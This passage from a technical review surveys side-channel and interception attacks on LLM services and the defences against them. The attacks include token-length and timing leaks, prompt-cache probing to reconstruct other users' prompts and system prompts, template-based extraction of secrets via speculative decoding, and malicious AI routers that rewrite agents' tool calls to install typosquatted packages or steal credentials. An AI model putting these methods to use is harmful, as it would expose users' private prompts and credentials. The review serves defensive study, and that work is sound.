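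NetShaper offers a guarantee called differential privacy, which limits what any observer can learn, however good its classifier is. In the standard definition, a shaper M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring streams x and x′ and any set S of possible traffic patterns,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Two streams are neighbouring if they differ by no more than an amount the designer chooses. If ε is small, two neighbouring streams produce any given pattern with nearly the same probability, and δ allows a small chance that this limit fails.

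Such a shaper can count the bytes waiting at the start of each interval, add random noise to the count, and send that many bytes. If 20 bytes are waiting and the noise is +13, it sends 33 bytes, 13 of them filler. If the noise is −6, it sends 14 and holds the other six for the next interval.

Suppose δ is zero and an observer initially considers two neighbouring conversations equally likely. With ε = 0.1, the observer can never become more than 52.5 per cent sure which one took place. With ε = 1, the limit is 73 per cent. The guarantee weakens as the observer sees more intervals. In the simplest method of accounting, the values of ε add up, so 500 intervals with ε = 0.01 each give a total of 5 and raise the limit to 99 per cent. The guarantee is also weaker for conversations that fall outside the designer's definition of neighbours, which may include pairs of very different length. A claim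 of differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε, the period it covers and the definition of neighbouring streams.

### Changing the prompt or the temperature

Users and app developers can change what the model writes, but not how the provider sends its records. Pouryousef and colleagues tested two ways to do this against their classifier, which identifies which of ten models sent a reply. When they added instructions before and after each prompt, accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. When they changed the temperature to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5, it fell to 75.0, 88.8 and 80.0 per cent respectively.

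The classifier had learned from traffic with the original prompts and a fixed temperature, so the test covers only an attacker who doesn't expect the change. An attacker who expected it could send reworded prompts to each model and retrain the classifier on the replies, which would probably restore some or all of its accuracy. Both methods can also make the model's answers worse, and the test didn't measure whether they hide the topic.

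Pouryousef and colleagues did not test padding or other changes to network traffic. They argue that a defence has to reshape the whole pattern, because sizes, times and bursts carry overlapping information.

They also found that the length of a request alone reveals a good deal about the category of prompt. The defences that providers apply to replies don't hide this length. The server can't pad a message that the user's device sends, so the app or browser would have to do it.

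### What providers have deployed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never responded despite repeated messages.

OpenAI's fix adds random characters in a field called "obfuscation". OpenAI tells programmers they can turn it off if they trust the network between their application and the service. It says the field is meant to "normalize payload sizes", which could mean making all messages equally long, but Microsoft describes the added text as random in length. Equal lengths would completely hide the size of each token, whereas random lengths could let an observer learn something about token sizes by averaging over many messages.

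Microsoft copied OpenAI's field for the models it hosts on Azure. According to Microsoft, Mistral added a field called "p" with a similar effect. Cloudflare had used that name in March 2024 for a field in Workers AI, its service for running models. Cloudflare also pads every stream that passes through AI Gateway, a product that sits between a customer's application and any provider. The padding protects the connection between the gateway and the application even if the provider doesn't pad its responses.

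Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the examples that Weiss and colleagues gave them, but found that the attack's accuracy varied greatly across other prompts and models. They still decided that the risk was worth fixing.

The purpose is less clear when a service only groups its tokens. McDonald and Bar Or think Google, Anthropic and Alibaba probably did this to send fewer messages or refresh the screen less often, not to protect users. Zhang and colleagues speculate that OpenAI's grouping of tokens in its API may have been a simple response to the 2024 attack. A company that batches tokens for speed may also change the batch size for speed, without considering what an eavesdropper would gain.

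| Provider | Treatment of streamed replies | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random-length field in Workers AI, and padding in AI Gateway | Protection | Cloudflare, March 2024 |
| OpenAI | API: added characters by default. Chatbot: batching and padding | Protection | OpenAI, undated; Zhang and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Microsoft Azure | Random-length field | Protection | Microsoft, November 2025 |
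| Mistral | Field called "p" | Protection | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| Anthropic and Google | Chatbots: batching and padding. APIs: about two tokens per packet | Protection in the chatbots; probably efficiency in the APIs | Zhang and colleagues, October 2025; McDonald and Bar Or, November 2025 |

The evidence for Anthropic and Google comes from outside researchers. All the accounts that give a date are at least a year old, so they don't establish exactly what each company does in December 2026.

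Padding needs only one more field, and Cloudflare says its customers didn't have to change anything because their software could ignore it. Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They note that common web frameworks don't support padding, which leaves many apps built on a protected service exposed, and they warn that a non-standard field can cause failures in software that expects OpenAI's usual format.

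### Hiding who is talking to whom

Users who don't want to depend on the provider can hide their destination with a VPN, which Microsoft recommends as additional protection. Because the VPN hides the AI provider's address, an observer in the café may have to pick out the chatbot traffic from the laptop's other traffic.

A VPN does not remove the pattern of packet sizes and timing, since it adds a nearly fixed number of bytes to each packet and forwards packets as they arrive. Some VPNs, including those that use the WireGuard protocol, round sizes up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which could hide the difference between a three-letter and a five-letter token but not between one token and a large group of tokens. In tests by Alhazbi and colleagues, a VPN made models harder to identify but did not prevent identification.

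No single Tor relay can identify both the user and the site they are visiting. Each of the four example records would fit into one of Tor's cells, which hold about 500 bytes, so the observer could no longer see the token lengths. The observer could still see the number, direction and timing of the cells, which website fingerprinting uses as evidence. Tor therefore works much like constant-length padding, but adds the delay of three relays.

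Oblivious HTTP, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024 as RFC 9458, separates a user's identity from the content of a request. The user's device encrypts the request for a gateway and sends it through a relay run by someone else. The relay's operator can see the user's address but can't read the request. If the AI provider runs the gateway, it can read and answer the request but sees only the relay's address, though the text itself may identify the user.

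Someone in the café can still record the sizes and times of the messages between the device and the relay. In its basic form, Oblivious HTTP encrypts each response as a single message, which prevents token-by-token streaming. A version that sent the response in pieces would need padding or batching like any other stream. Zhang and colleagues suggest making Oblivious HTTP part of a standard set of protections for language-model applications, alongside defences that change the traffic.

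### Turning streaming off

The simplest way to remove the long series of records is to send the whole reply at once. Microsoft recommends this to users concerned about privacy. According to OpenAI's programming guide *Streaming responses*, the company's API does this unless the customer asks for streaming. The four example tokens would then arrive together in 120 bytes, and a 500-token reply would reveal only its total size and the time it took.

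Without streaming, the user receives nothing until the whole reply has been generated, which takes ten seconds for 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second. This delay hardly matters for a program that processes documents overnight, but it does for someone chatting on a phone, particularly if a reasoning model first writes thousands of tokens that the user never sees.

The total size and time can still reveal information. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used only these to identify the language of a user's translations, after observing enough requests. A server could weaken this attack by rounding the size up to the next multiple of 4,096 bytes and delaying short replies, which makes users wait even longer.

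An agent also calls the model many times for one task. Even without streaming, an observer can count the requests and responses and measure the gaps between them. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the traffic of agent teams revealed the kind of task more than half the time, even without information on size. Those agents streamed their replies, so the attack might do worse without streaming, but the sequence of calls would still be visible.

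## What an adversary gains by sending or shaping queries

The padding, batching and fixed schedules described above protect against an observer who only records the traffic a user produces. A querying adversary is active because it sends requests or writes part of the victim's prompt, and it can bypass some of these defences without interfering with packets in transit. It can repeat a noisy measurement until the noise averages out, or choose an input that makes the response time depend on a secret. If customers share a cache, it can also learn what other people have recently sent.

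### Averaging out random delay

A provider might add a random delay to each response to hide how long the computation took. Suppose a response takes 5 milliseconds longer when the answer to some private yes-or-no question is yes, and the added delay has a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The adversary learns the average time for each answer from practice queries, then guesses "yes" when the measured time is above the midpoint between the two averages.

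Let Δ be the true difference and σ the standard deviation of the delay. Each average lies Δ/2 from the midpoint, so the guess is wrong when the noise exceeds Δ/2 in the wrong direction. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of this is Φ(−Δ/2σ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With these numbers it is Φ(−0.05), or 48 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. But the average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of only σ/√n, so

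error = Φ(−Δ√n / 2σ)

An error of 5 per cent requires Δ√n / 2σ = 1.645, which gives n ≈ 1,080.

| Measurements averaged | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 400 | 16% |
| 1,080 | 5% |
| 2,160 | 1% |

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), which describes a system for hiding the use of shared caches, gives the adversary's advantage from a single measurement as about 0.4Δ/σ when the difference Δ is small. The scale runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. Here the advantage is 0.04, so the adversary is again right 52 per cent of the time and wrong 48 per cent.

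Lengthening the random delays adds only limited protection. If every delay from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds means a maximum of 173 milliseconds and an average of 87 milliseconds. Doubling the range raises the average delay for every user to 173 milliseconds. It also raises the number of measurements the adversary needs to about 4,330, which a program can still collect in a few hours.

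With a delay of this kind, an adversary can do better than averaging by looking for a response in the first 5 milliseconds of the range for "no". A "yes" response can never arrive in that window, so a single measurement there shows that the answer is "no". When the answer is "no", each measurement has a 2.9 per cent chance of falling in the window, so about 80 measurements bring the error down to 5 per cent if nothing else adds noise.

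A passive observer has to wait for the victim to repeat a request. At one request a day, collecting 1,080 measurements would take about three years. A defence that looks adequate against a passive observer may therefore fail within an afternoon against an adversary who can trigger the requests.

### Writing part of the victim's prompt

Carlini and Nasr study a malicious app developer who writes the template around a user's private text but can see only the response times. In their first active attack, the private text was one of 1,000 known questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The researchers paired each question with each of 100 additions, such as "speak like a pirate when answering", timed the first 100 tokens of every reply, and trained a classifier for each addition. The developer's app then sent the user's question 100 times, each time with a different addition.

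They compare the method to boosting, which combines many weak guesses into a strong one. Varying the addition helps more than sending 100 identical requests, because two questions that produce similar timings with one addition may produce different timings with another. They identified the question every time on each of the five open-source speed-up techniques they tested. Twenty additions were enough when they ignored network delay.

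That attack needs a list of possible prompts. To recover secrets that aren't on a list, Carlini and Nasr used the difference in ability between the two models in speculative decoding. They put a sentence such as "The secret number is 527. Do not reveal it." in the prompt and added a yes-or-no question about the first digit. The small draft model always answered "no" to the best version of the question, while the large target model usually answered correctly.

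If the question in the template is whether the first digit is 6, both models output "no". The target model accepts the draft, and the next tokens can follow immediately. If the question is whether the first digit is 5, the target model rejects "no" and outputs "yes", and the second token comes only after another round. A pause after the first token therefore means the answer is yes. The developer tries the possible digits in turn, then moves on to the next position.

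The wording of the question greatly affects how often it works. "Is the first digit in the number X?" worked only 56.2 per cent of the time, because both models could often answer it. Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o rephrase the question, kept the versions that best separated the two models, and repeated this for ten rounds. "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?" worked 97.2 per cent of the time on a 7-billion-parameter target model. With a 70-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter draft model, their best question worked 99.3 per cent of the time. The rephrasing cost about 20 cents, and testing the candidates took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

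Knowing the models' parameters added surprisingly little. Carlini and Nasr tried GCG, an optimisation method that uses a model's gradients to search for effective text. It could distinguish between prompts in a small fixed set but never found a question that reliably extracted secrets, even though the rephrasing had already shown that such questions exist.

The paper's summary mentions recovering phone and credit card numbers from open-source systems, but the secrets in the experiment were numbers from 1 to 1,000. Carlini and Nasr report the success rate for individual questions, not for recovering a whole phone or card number. Recovering a 16-digit number with ten questions per digit takes 160 questions. If each question succeeds 97.2 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is about 1 per cent. Taking a majority vote over three equally good wordings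 of each question, again with independent errors, would raise that chance to 69 per cent. Repeating the same wording would help much less, since a model that misreads a question once may well misread it again.

An adversary with this much control may not need speculative decoding. The adversary could write the template so that the model outputs 500 words if the number begins with 5 and "no" otherwise. The total response time would then reveal whether the number begins with 5. Carlini and Nasr did not test this.

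The proposed defence is to send tokens on a fixed schedule. This removes the difference in token timing, whereas an adversary can average out random delays. Sending one message every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but raised bandwidth by 50 to 300 per cent. At one every 80 milliseconds, the extra bandwidth fell below 10 per cent and each token arrived 4 to 13 milliseconds later. A fixed schedule would not stop the 500-word trick unless the server also hid how long each reply lasts.

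### Extracting the data behind the guesses

An adversary can also target the provider's data. Wei and colleagues attacked the datastore from which REST retrieves its draft tokens. When several tokens arrive together, the datastore must contain that sequence. A malicious customer can therefore collect these sequences one by one by sending prompts and observing which tokens in the replies arrive together.

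The choice of prompt determined how quickly the researchers extracted the data. They filled the datastore with 120,000 conversations from the public ShareGPT collection and ran each strategy for three hours.

| What the customer asked for | Unique sequences after 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Paragraphs using common English words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
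| Continuations of sequences already leaked | 35,000 | 200,000 |

The paper reports a leak rate of more than 25 tokens per second. This figure counts tokens shown to be in the datastore, many of which probably belong to ordinary phrases. The target model also accepts only tokens it would have chosen itself, so a private phone number in the datastore would appear only if the model were about to write it anyway. The attack is therefore better at confirming that a phrase is present than at revealing something unexpected.

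Padding doesn't help here, since the customer decrypts the messages and can count the tokens in each one. Sending several rounds together would make it harder to tell which tokens came from the same round. Wei and colleagues recommend filling the datastore only with public data and anonymising any personal details. This removes the secret, but it also prevents a company from using its own documents or its customers' conversations to speed up its model.

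### Testing whether someone else sent a prompt

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, computing numbers called keys and values for every token. With prompt caching, the server stores these for reuse. Each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it, so the server can reuse them only when a later prompt starts with the same tokens. A match, called a hit, makes the reply start sooner.

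Suppose a law firm pastes a 10,000-token merger agreement into a chatbot, and a rival has a copy. The rival can send the same agreement with its own question and time the reply, without needing to observe the law firm's network. If the service shares its cache between customers and the reply starts unusually fast, somebody has recently sent that document. The rival can't tell from the timing who sent it, but it may be obvious if only a few people have the agreement.

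This works better when a cache hit saves more time. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time saved grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrinks as the server gets busier. On Sun and Xiao's test cluster, one request was almost always enough to detect a hit of 16,384 tokens, but a hit of 2,048 tokens saved only 20 to 40 milliseconds, too little to distinguish from queueing delays of several seconds.

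In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether commercial services leaked in this way. Using their own prompts, they played both victim and attacker and timed two sets of requests, one that should hit the cache if the service shared it and one that could not. They then applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of times and calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if both came from the same distribution. The test makes no assumption about how the delays are distributed, which is useful when an outsider knows little about the servers.

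Tests in autumn 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all their customers. According to Sun and Xiao, providers have since restricted sharing to within a single account, such as an organisation, workspace or project.

An attacker who wants to know whether a victim sent a particular document can't repeat this measurement as the auditors did, with fresh prompts for each trial. The attacker's first request puts the document's text into the cache, so a second would be fast whether or not the victim had sent it. The attacker must rely on the first measurement, or wait until the server discards the cached text and hope that the victim sends it again. Random delay therefore protects against this attack better than the averaging formula suggests.

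### Recovering a prompt piece by piece

An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can guess the next part, test the guess against the cache, and continue from the correct guess. With 1,000 plausible tokens at each of ten positions, there are 10³⁰ possible passages, but testing one position at a time takes at most 10,000 guesses. Because each guess is a different text, the attacker gets a first measurement for each one.

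Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used this kind of search to recover a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, with an average of 111.46 queries per token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, reconstructed other users' prompts in three scenarios that differed in how much the adversary knew beforehand. The adversary doesn't always need precise timing. Some servers answer the requests with the longest cached match first, so the order of the replies can reveal a hit, as Sun and Xiao note.

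*InputSnatch* (Zheng et al., 2024) also demonstrates attacks on semantic caches, which store whole answers and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning, so an attacker doesn't have to match the victim's exact wording.

These attacks are harder on a commercial service than the estimated number of guesses suggests. Many systems cache text in blocks, often of 16 tokens, so an attacker can confirm a guess only if the entire block is right. Some services don't cache prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens. That minimum protects a short private question sent on its own, but not one sent through a coding agent, because the agent puts long public instructions first. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 sets of such instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each contained between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that an attacker could reproduce exactly, enough to meet the minimum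 before the user's own text began.

### Separate caches and shared accounts

Giving each customer a separate cache is the most direct defence. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI now separates caches by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Microsoft's Azure by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. The open-source server vLLM shares its cache by default, but each request can include a "salt", a value that prevents it from matching requests with a different salt.

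Separation by account repeats work, since the service must process the same long document twice if two customers send it. In Sun and Xiao's tests, this separation kept 94.5 per cent of the throughput of full sharing when customers mostly continued their own conversations, and 80.2 per cent when many of them used the same documents.

Separation by account also fails to protect people who share an account without knowing it. Many customers reach a model through a relay, a company that forwards their requests to the provider under its own name. If the relay uses one provider account for everybody, the provider treats them as a single customer with a single cache. Sun and colleagues found that all five open-source relay programs they tested let one customer detect another's prompts on both OpenAI and Anthropic when customers shared a provider account. They also found that separate accounts on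 OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, shared cached text for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried 33.7 per cent of the traffic by volume.

Their tests didn't depend on timing. Providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, because these cost less, and the relay passes this number on. To show that a hit was genuine, the researchers sent four requests:

1. The first customer sends a new random text, and the count is zero.
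2. The second customer sends the same text. A positive count means that it has reached the first customer's cached data.
3. The first customer sends the text again, to confirm that the cache is still working.
4. The second customer sends an unrelated text, which should give zero.

On one commercial route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive pieces of a test secret containing 16 bits of information, equivalent to identifying one possibility out of 65,536. They planted the secret themselves and controlled the conditions, so this shows that the attack is possible but not that it would work on an arbitrary customer's prompt.

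A relay can fix the leak by attaching a separate label to each customer's requests, provided the label reaches the provider's cache. Sun and colleagues estimate that costs would rise by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent if customers still shared the cached public instructions at the start of their requests and were separated only after that point.

Users who share a company account may have reasons to keep secrets from each other. Sun and Xiao point out that a thief with a stolen API key could test guesses about what its owner had sent, and that an AI agent could do the same for an attacker who had planted instructions in a web page. They argue for isolating every request by default, which would make the service repeat much more work unless it finds another way to hide cache hits.

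### Limiting, watching and delaying the guesses

Rate limits slow any attack that takes many queries. At 60 requests a minute, 1,080 measurements take 18 minutes, and recovering 100 tokens at Song and colleagues' rate takes about three hours. By then the server may have discarded the victim's text, since Pennas and colleagues list a lifetime of 5 to 60 minutes for OpenAI's cache. But an attacker with ten accounts on the same cache needs a tenth of the time, and a limit low enough to stop that attacker would also stop many businesses. A rate limit also doesn't stop someone who sends a single request to test for a known document.

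Some defences look for suspicious patterns instead. CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, detects text that a second user shares with the first. It lets the second user reuse the cache for that text, then flags the text so that other users can no longer match anything beyond it. Compared with separate caches, it raised cache reuse by up to 70 per cent and cut response delays by up to 30 per cent.

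The defence doesn't protect secrets in the first cached block or secrets the attacker guesses on the first attempt. Pennas and colleagues simulated guessing on four collections of prompts and found that an attacker could recover an average of 3.24 per cent on the first attempt. Sun and Xiao object that the first attempt is the one that counts, because afterwards the attacker's own request is in the cache. Each is right about a different kind of attack. An attacker reconstructing an unknown prompt will usually guess wrong at first and be blocked, but one who already has a copy of the merger agreement needs only one attempt.

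*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive text. Spreading the guesses over several accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the system keeps one count for each text across all accounts. Once the count passes a limit, the server still uses the cache but delays the whole reply so that it looks like a cache miss. Yan and Zhang report that this reduced the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of guessing. They don't claim to hide the result of the first few guesses, so their system has the same gap as CacheSolidarity.

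Making every reply as slow as the slowest cache miss would close that gap, but it would also lose the speed that caching provides. Sun and Xiao's Isonomy puts most of the delay on requests that benefit from someone else's cached text. In one test, its faster version delayed these by 340 milliseconds on average and other requests by 19. For each hit, it estimates when the reply would have been ready without the cached text and holds the reply until about then. The processor doesn't have to redo the work, so it can serve other customers in the meantime.

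In tests on up to eight servers running an 8-billion-parameter model, Isonomy reduced the estimated advantage of a single probe from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. Its faster version kept 98.4 per cent of the throughput of full sharing, more than separation by account did. On eight servers, this version delayed the median hit by 0.28 seconds, so customers lose much of the speed-up while the provider keeps the savings. For the longest hits, the experiment was too small to distinguish a modest leak from noise. Small leaks could also add up if an attacker tested many texts that the same victim was likely to have sent.

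Besides hiding the delay, Isonomy reports and charges for each hidden hit as a miss. Otherwise, the bill or the reported token count could reveal the hit, and the four-request test above would still work. Isonomy also assumes that customers can't detect a hit through its effect on their other requests, which might spend less time in the queue. Sun and Xiao checked this on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services by sending either a very long or a very short prompt and timing small requests sent around it. They couldn't tell from the timings which prompt they had sent. That result covers only the routes they tested, and a small private server with a few users could behave quite differently.

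### Learning about the model

An adversary can also use queries to learn which model a provider runs. LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Padding, batching and constant timing don't prevent this, because the adversary reads the answers as an ordinary user. LLMmap reveals only which model answers the adversary's own questions, whereas passive identification can reveal which model someone else is using. A provider can block questions about a model's identity, but ordinary questions that different models answer differently are harder to filter out.

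An adversary can learn other details from response times alone. Gu and colleagues used timing differences caused by caching to infer that an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, was a decoder-only Transformer. In that design, each token's computation depends only on earlier text, so a service can reuse its computation for the beginning of a prompt when another prompt starts the same way.

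The first attack in *Leaky Language Models* (Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram, 2026) measures how long a service takes to generate each token. It uses these timings to detect whether the service uses speculative decoding and to estimate how much text the draft model can take into account. The paper reports that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 used speculative decoding with a draft context of roughly 128,000 tokens. An attacker could use such a test to decide whether to try Carlini and Nasr's digit questions on a service.

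Their second attack estimates the number of layers, the width of the network and the number of attention heads, which relate tokens to one another. The researchers modelled how these design choices affect speed on modern NVIDIA processors, then searched for designs that would produce the measured times. In tests on Llama models, whose designs are public, a nearly correct design was among the ten best guesses more than 90 per cent of the time. Sending tokens at a constant rate would hide the timing that both attacks use, but the provider would have to do this for every customer because it can't tell which of them is measuring.

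## Changing traffic in transit, and reading it where encryption ends

An adversary who can modify traffic can't alter a TLS record without the receiver noticing, but can still interfere with packet delivery. Suppose a chatbot is sending "Take two tablets, but never with alcohol" to someone on a café's Wi-Fi. Whoever controls the router can't change "never" to "always" or cut words from the middle, but can stop forwarding packets after "tablets". The screen will then show only "Take two tablets" until the app notices that the connection has failed.

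An attacker can close a TCP connection by forging a reset. Some chatbots use QUIC instead, where this attack normally fails because QUIC encrypts the message that closes a connection. A hostile router can still drop packets under either protocol.

### A man in the middle with a trusted certificate

To read the conversation, the attacker has to impersonate the provider while the laptop is setting up the connection. An attempt by the café's router might go as follows:

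1. The laptop sends a ClientHello meant for chat.example. The router keeps it and answers with its own share of the key exchange, so the laptop and the router now hold the same keys.
2. The router must present a certificate for chat.example. It can copy the provider's genuine one, which is public, but it must also sign the handshake with the matching private key, which it doesn't have. A home-made certificate fails as well, because no authority that the laptop trusts has signed it.
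3. Suppose the attacker has tricked a trusted certificate authority into issuing a certificate that pairs the name chat.example with the attacker's own key. The name, the dates and the signatures now all pass the laptop's checks.
4. The router opens an ordinary connection to the real provider and passes messages between the two sides. It can read and rewrite everything, and the user gets no warning.

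A laptop trusts many certificate authorities, and Barnes and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to subvert only one of them. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's domains, and someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 IP addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack because it had a built-in list of the correct keys for Google's sites.

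Certificate Transparency extends this protection to sites without such a list. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs that accept additions but no deletions, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it. Chrome and Safari reject a public certificate that doesn't come with these promises. The browser therefore refuses the café attacker's false certificate at step 3 unless it has been logged, in which case the provider can find a certificate it never requested and have it revoked.

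The second outcome depends on the provider watching the logs, and the attacker can read conversations until browsers stop accepting the certificate. Programs that call a model's API are often less well protected than browsers, because common programming libraries check the chain of signatures but not the logs. A certificate that Chrome rejects might therefore still work against a coding agent.

### Delaying and dropping packets

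An adversary who can't decrypt traffic may still learn more by disturbing it than by recording it. *TARANET* (2018), which describes an anonymity network designed to resist traffic analysis, defines active traffic analysis as delaying or dropping packets to create recognisable patterns. An attacker could delay a user's packets in a distinctive rhythm before they enter a VPN, then look for the same rhythm in the traffic reaching an AI provider.

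Interference can also separate data that the server would otherwise mix. With HTTP/2, a web server can send several files in alternating pieces, which makes it hard for an eavesdropper to work out the size of each file. Some researchers had proposed this mixing as a defence. In 2020, Mitra, Vairam and colleagues showed in *Depending on HTTP/2 for Privacy?* that a hostile router could prevent the mixing by holding back the request for the second file until the server had finished sending the first.

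They tested this on a political quiz site by loading the results page 100 times at each setting. The table shows how often the page was sent separately from other files, which made its size visible.

| Interference | Page travelled separately |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Requests spaced 25 ms further apart | 46% |
| Requests spaced 50 ms further apart | 54% |
| Requests spaced 100 ms further apart | 54% |
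| 50 ms spacing, less bandwidth, and 80% of the server's packets dropped for six seconds | About 90% |

Longer delays stopped helping because the browser treated its requests as lost and resent them, which caused more mixing. Dropping packets solved this by making the browser cancel its unfinished downloads and start again.

Mitra and colleagues then tested the attack on about 500 volunteers who took the quiz. The results page shows the emblems of eight political parties in the order of the user's preference, so the order of the image sizes reveals the user's politics. The attack always identified a single chosen file. When it targeted the page and all eight emblems together, it identified the first emblem 90 per cent of the time and some later ones only 62 to 64 per cent.

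They write that their adversary needs the same privileges as a passive eavesdropper, since anyone with full control of a router can both record and delay packets. They also assume that users will blame the disruption on a bad network. A defence that seemed to work against a passive eavesdropper therefore failed against an attacker in the same position who interfered with the traffic.

*An Active De-anonymizing Attack Against Tor Web Traffic* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to Tor. The attacker runs the first relay and delays the user's data at five chosen points, so that the replies to different requests arrive separately. The attack identified websites with up to 98.64 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.95 per cent for a passive attack. When users could also visit unmonitored sites, it detected 90.96 per cent of visits to monitored sites, with a false-alarm rate of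 3.9 per cent. At those rates, if users made 100 visits to unmonitored sites for each visit to a monitored one, only about 19 per cent of alarms would be correct.

No published experiment appears to have used delays or dropped packets to sharpen an attack on an AI service. McDonald and Bar Or, for example, assume an adversary who only observes, as do Zhang and colleagues. An attack that interferes with traffic seems feasible in at least two ways. When an agent sends several requests at once over one connection, an attacker who controls a router could hold back all but the first to get the cleanly separated traces that many laboratory studies assume. The attacker could also record the start of a reply, reset the connection before the user's program receives any of it, and record another reply when the program tries again. The attacker would then have repeated measurements of the same prompt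 without needing an account or any control over the prompt's wording.

Throttling could also make the attack harder. If the server can't send tokens as fast as the model produces them, its software may put several into one record, which would hide their individual lengths.

### Intermediaries that hold the plaintext

An attacker who controls a machine where TLS ends doesn't need to do any of this. A company's inspection proxy is one such machine. The company adds its own certificate authority to its employees' computers, and browsers don't require certificates from locally added authorities to appear in the public logs. The proxy can therefore intercept traffic without triggering the browser warning that would expose an attacker in a café.

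A content-delivery network, which answers requests from machines close to the user, often holds a valid certificate for the website and decrypts its traffic. Relays that forward customers' requests to model providers, also called AI gateways or routers, hold the plaintext too. Companies use gateways to manage spending and switch between models, and individuals buy access from resellers because it is cheaper or a provider doesn't serve their country. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), New API, an open-source router, has 1.25 million downloads.

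Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, call such a router a man in the middle by design. It needs no false certificate because the customer deliberately connects to it, and it holds the prompt, the reply and any passwords in them as readable text.

A passive router forwards everything unchanged and keeps a copy, which the customer can't detect. An active router alters the traffic, which is especially dangerous for agents because a model's reply may contain a tool call, an instruction that the agent carries out on the user's computer. The router could change a command that installs the software package "requests" so that it installs "reqeusts" instead, a malicious package that the attacker has published under the misspelt name.

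### Measurements of AI routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones for both kinds of behaviour. Crosley (2026), drawing on the full study, reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the researchers ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, carried out every tool call that came back and watched the effects. They also planted Amazon cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency key in the traffic to see whether anyone would use them.

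| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a tool call to run an attacker's command or install its package | 1 | 8 |
| Rewrote tool calls only under certain conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of the planted Amazon credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One router attacked only after the first 50 requests. Another attacked only projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking the user for approval. A short test would have missed both attacks. The figures for theft are also minimums, because a router that stored every prompt but never used the credentials would have appeared harmless. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the rates may not apply to large commercial gateways.

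An honest router may pass requests to a dishonest one. Crosley gives the study's example of a reseller who buys from an aggregator, which buys from another gateway, which contacts the provider. The customer chooses only the reseller, but each intermediary can read everything. To test this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Other operators began sending customers' traffic through them, and the decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without approval.

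Attackers can also exploit a gateway run by an honest operator. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies run themselves. The flaw let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to an address they chose. LiteLLM's developers released fixes in August 2026.

A second study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected code in the 3,332 responses it screened. This doesn't contradict the earlier study. If 9 in every 428 relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose relays with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and they sent harmless, separate requests that might not trigger a conditional attack.

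Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for identical requests. These relays may have added hidden instructions to the prompt or reported a false count, and the customer cannot tell which.

### Chatbots that send conversations to trackers

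A chatbot's own website can also pass conversations to other companies. For *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers (advertising and analytics companies whose scripts run on the page) and nine sent the user's exact prompt.

| Type of platform | Tested | Sent titles | Sent exact prompts |
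|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Education, health and law | 17 | 8 | 5 |

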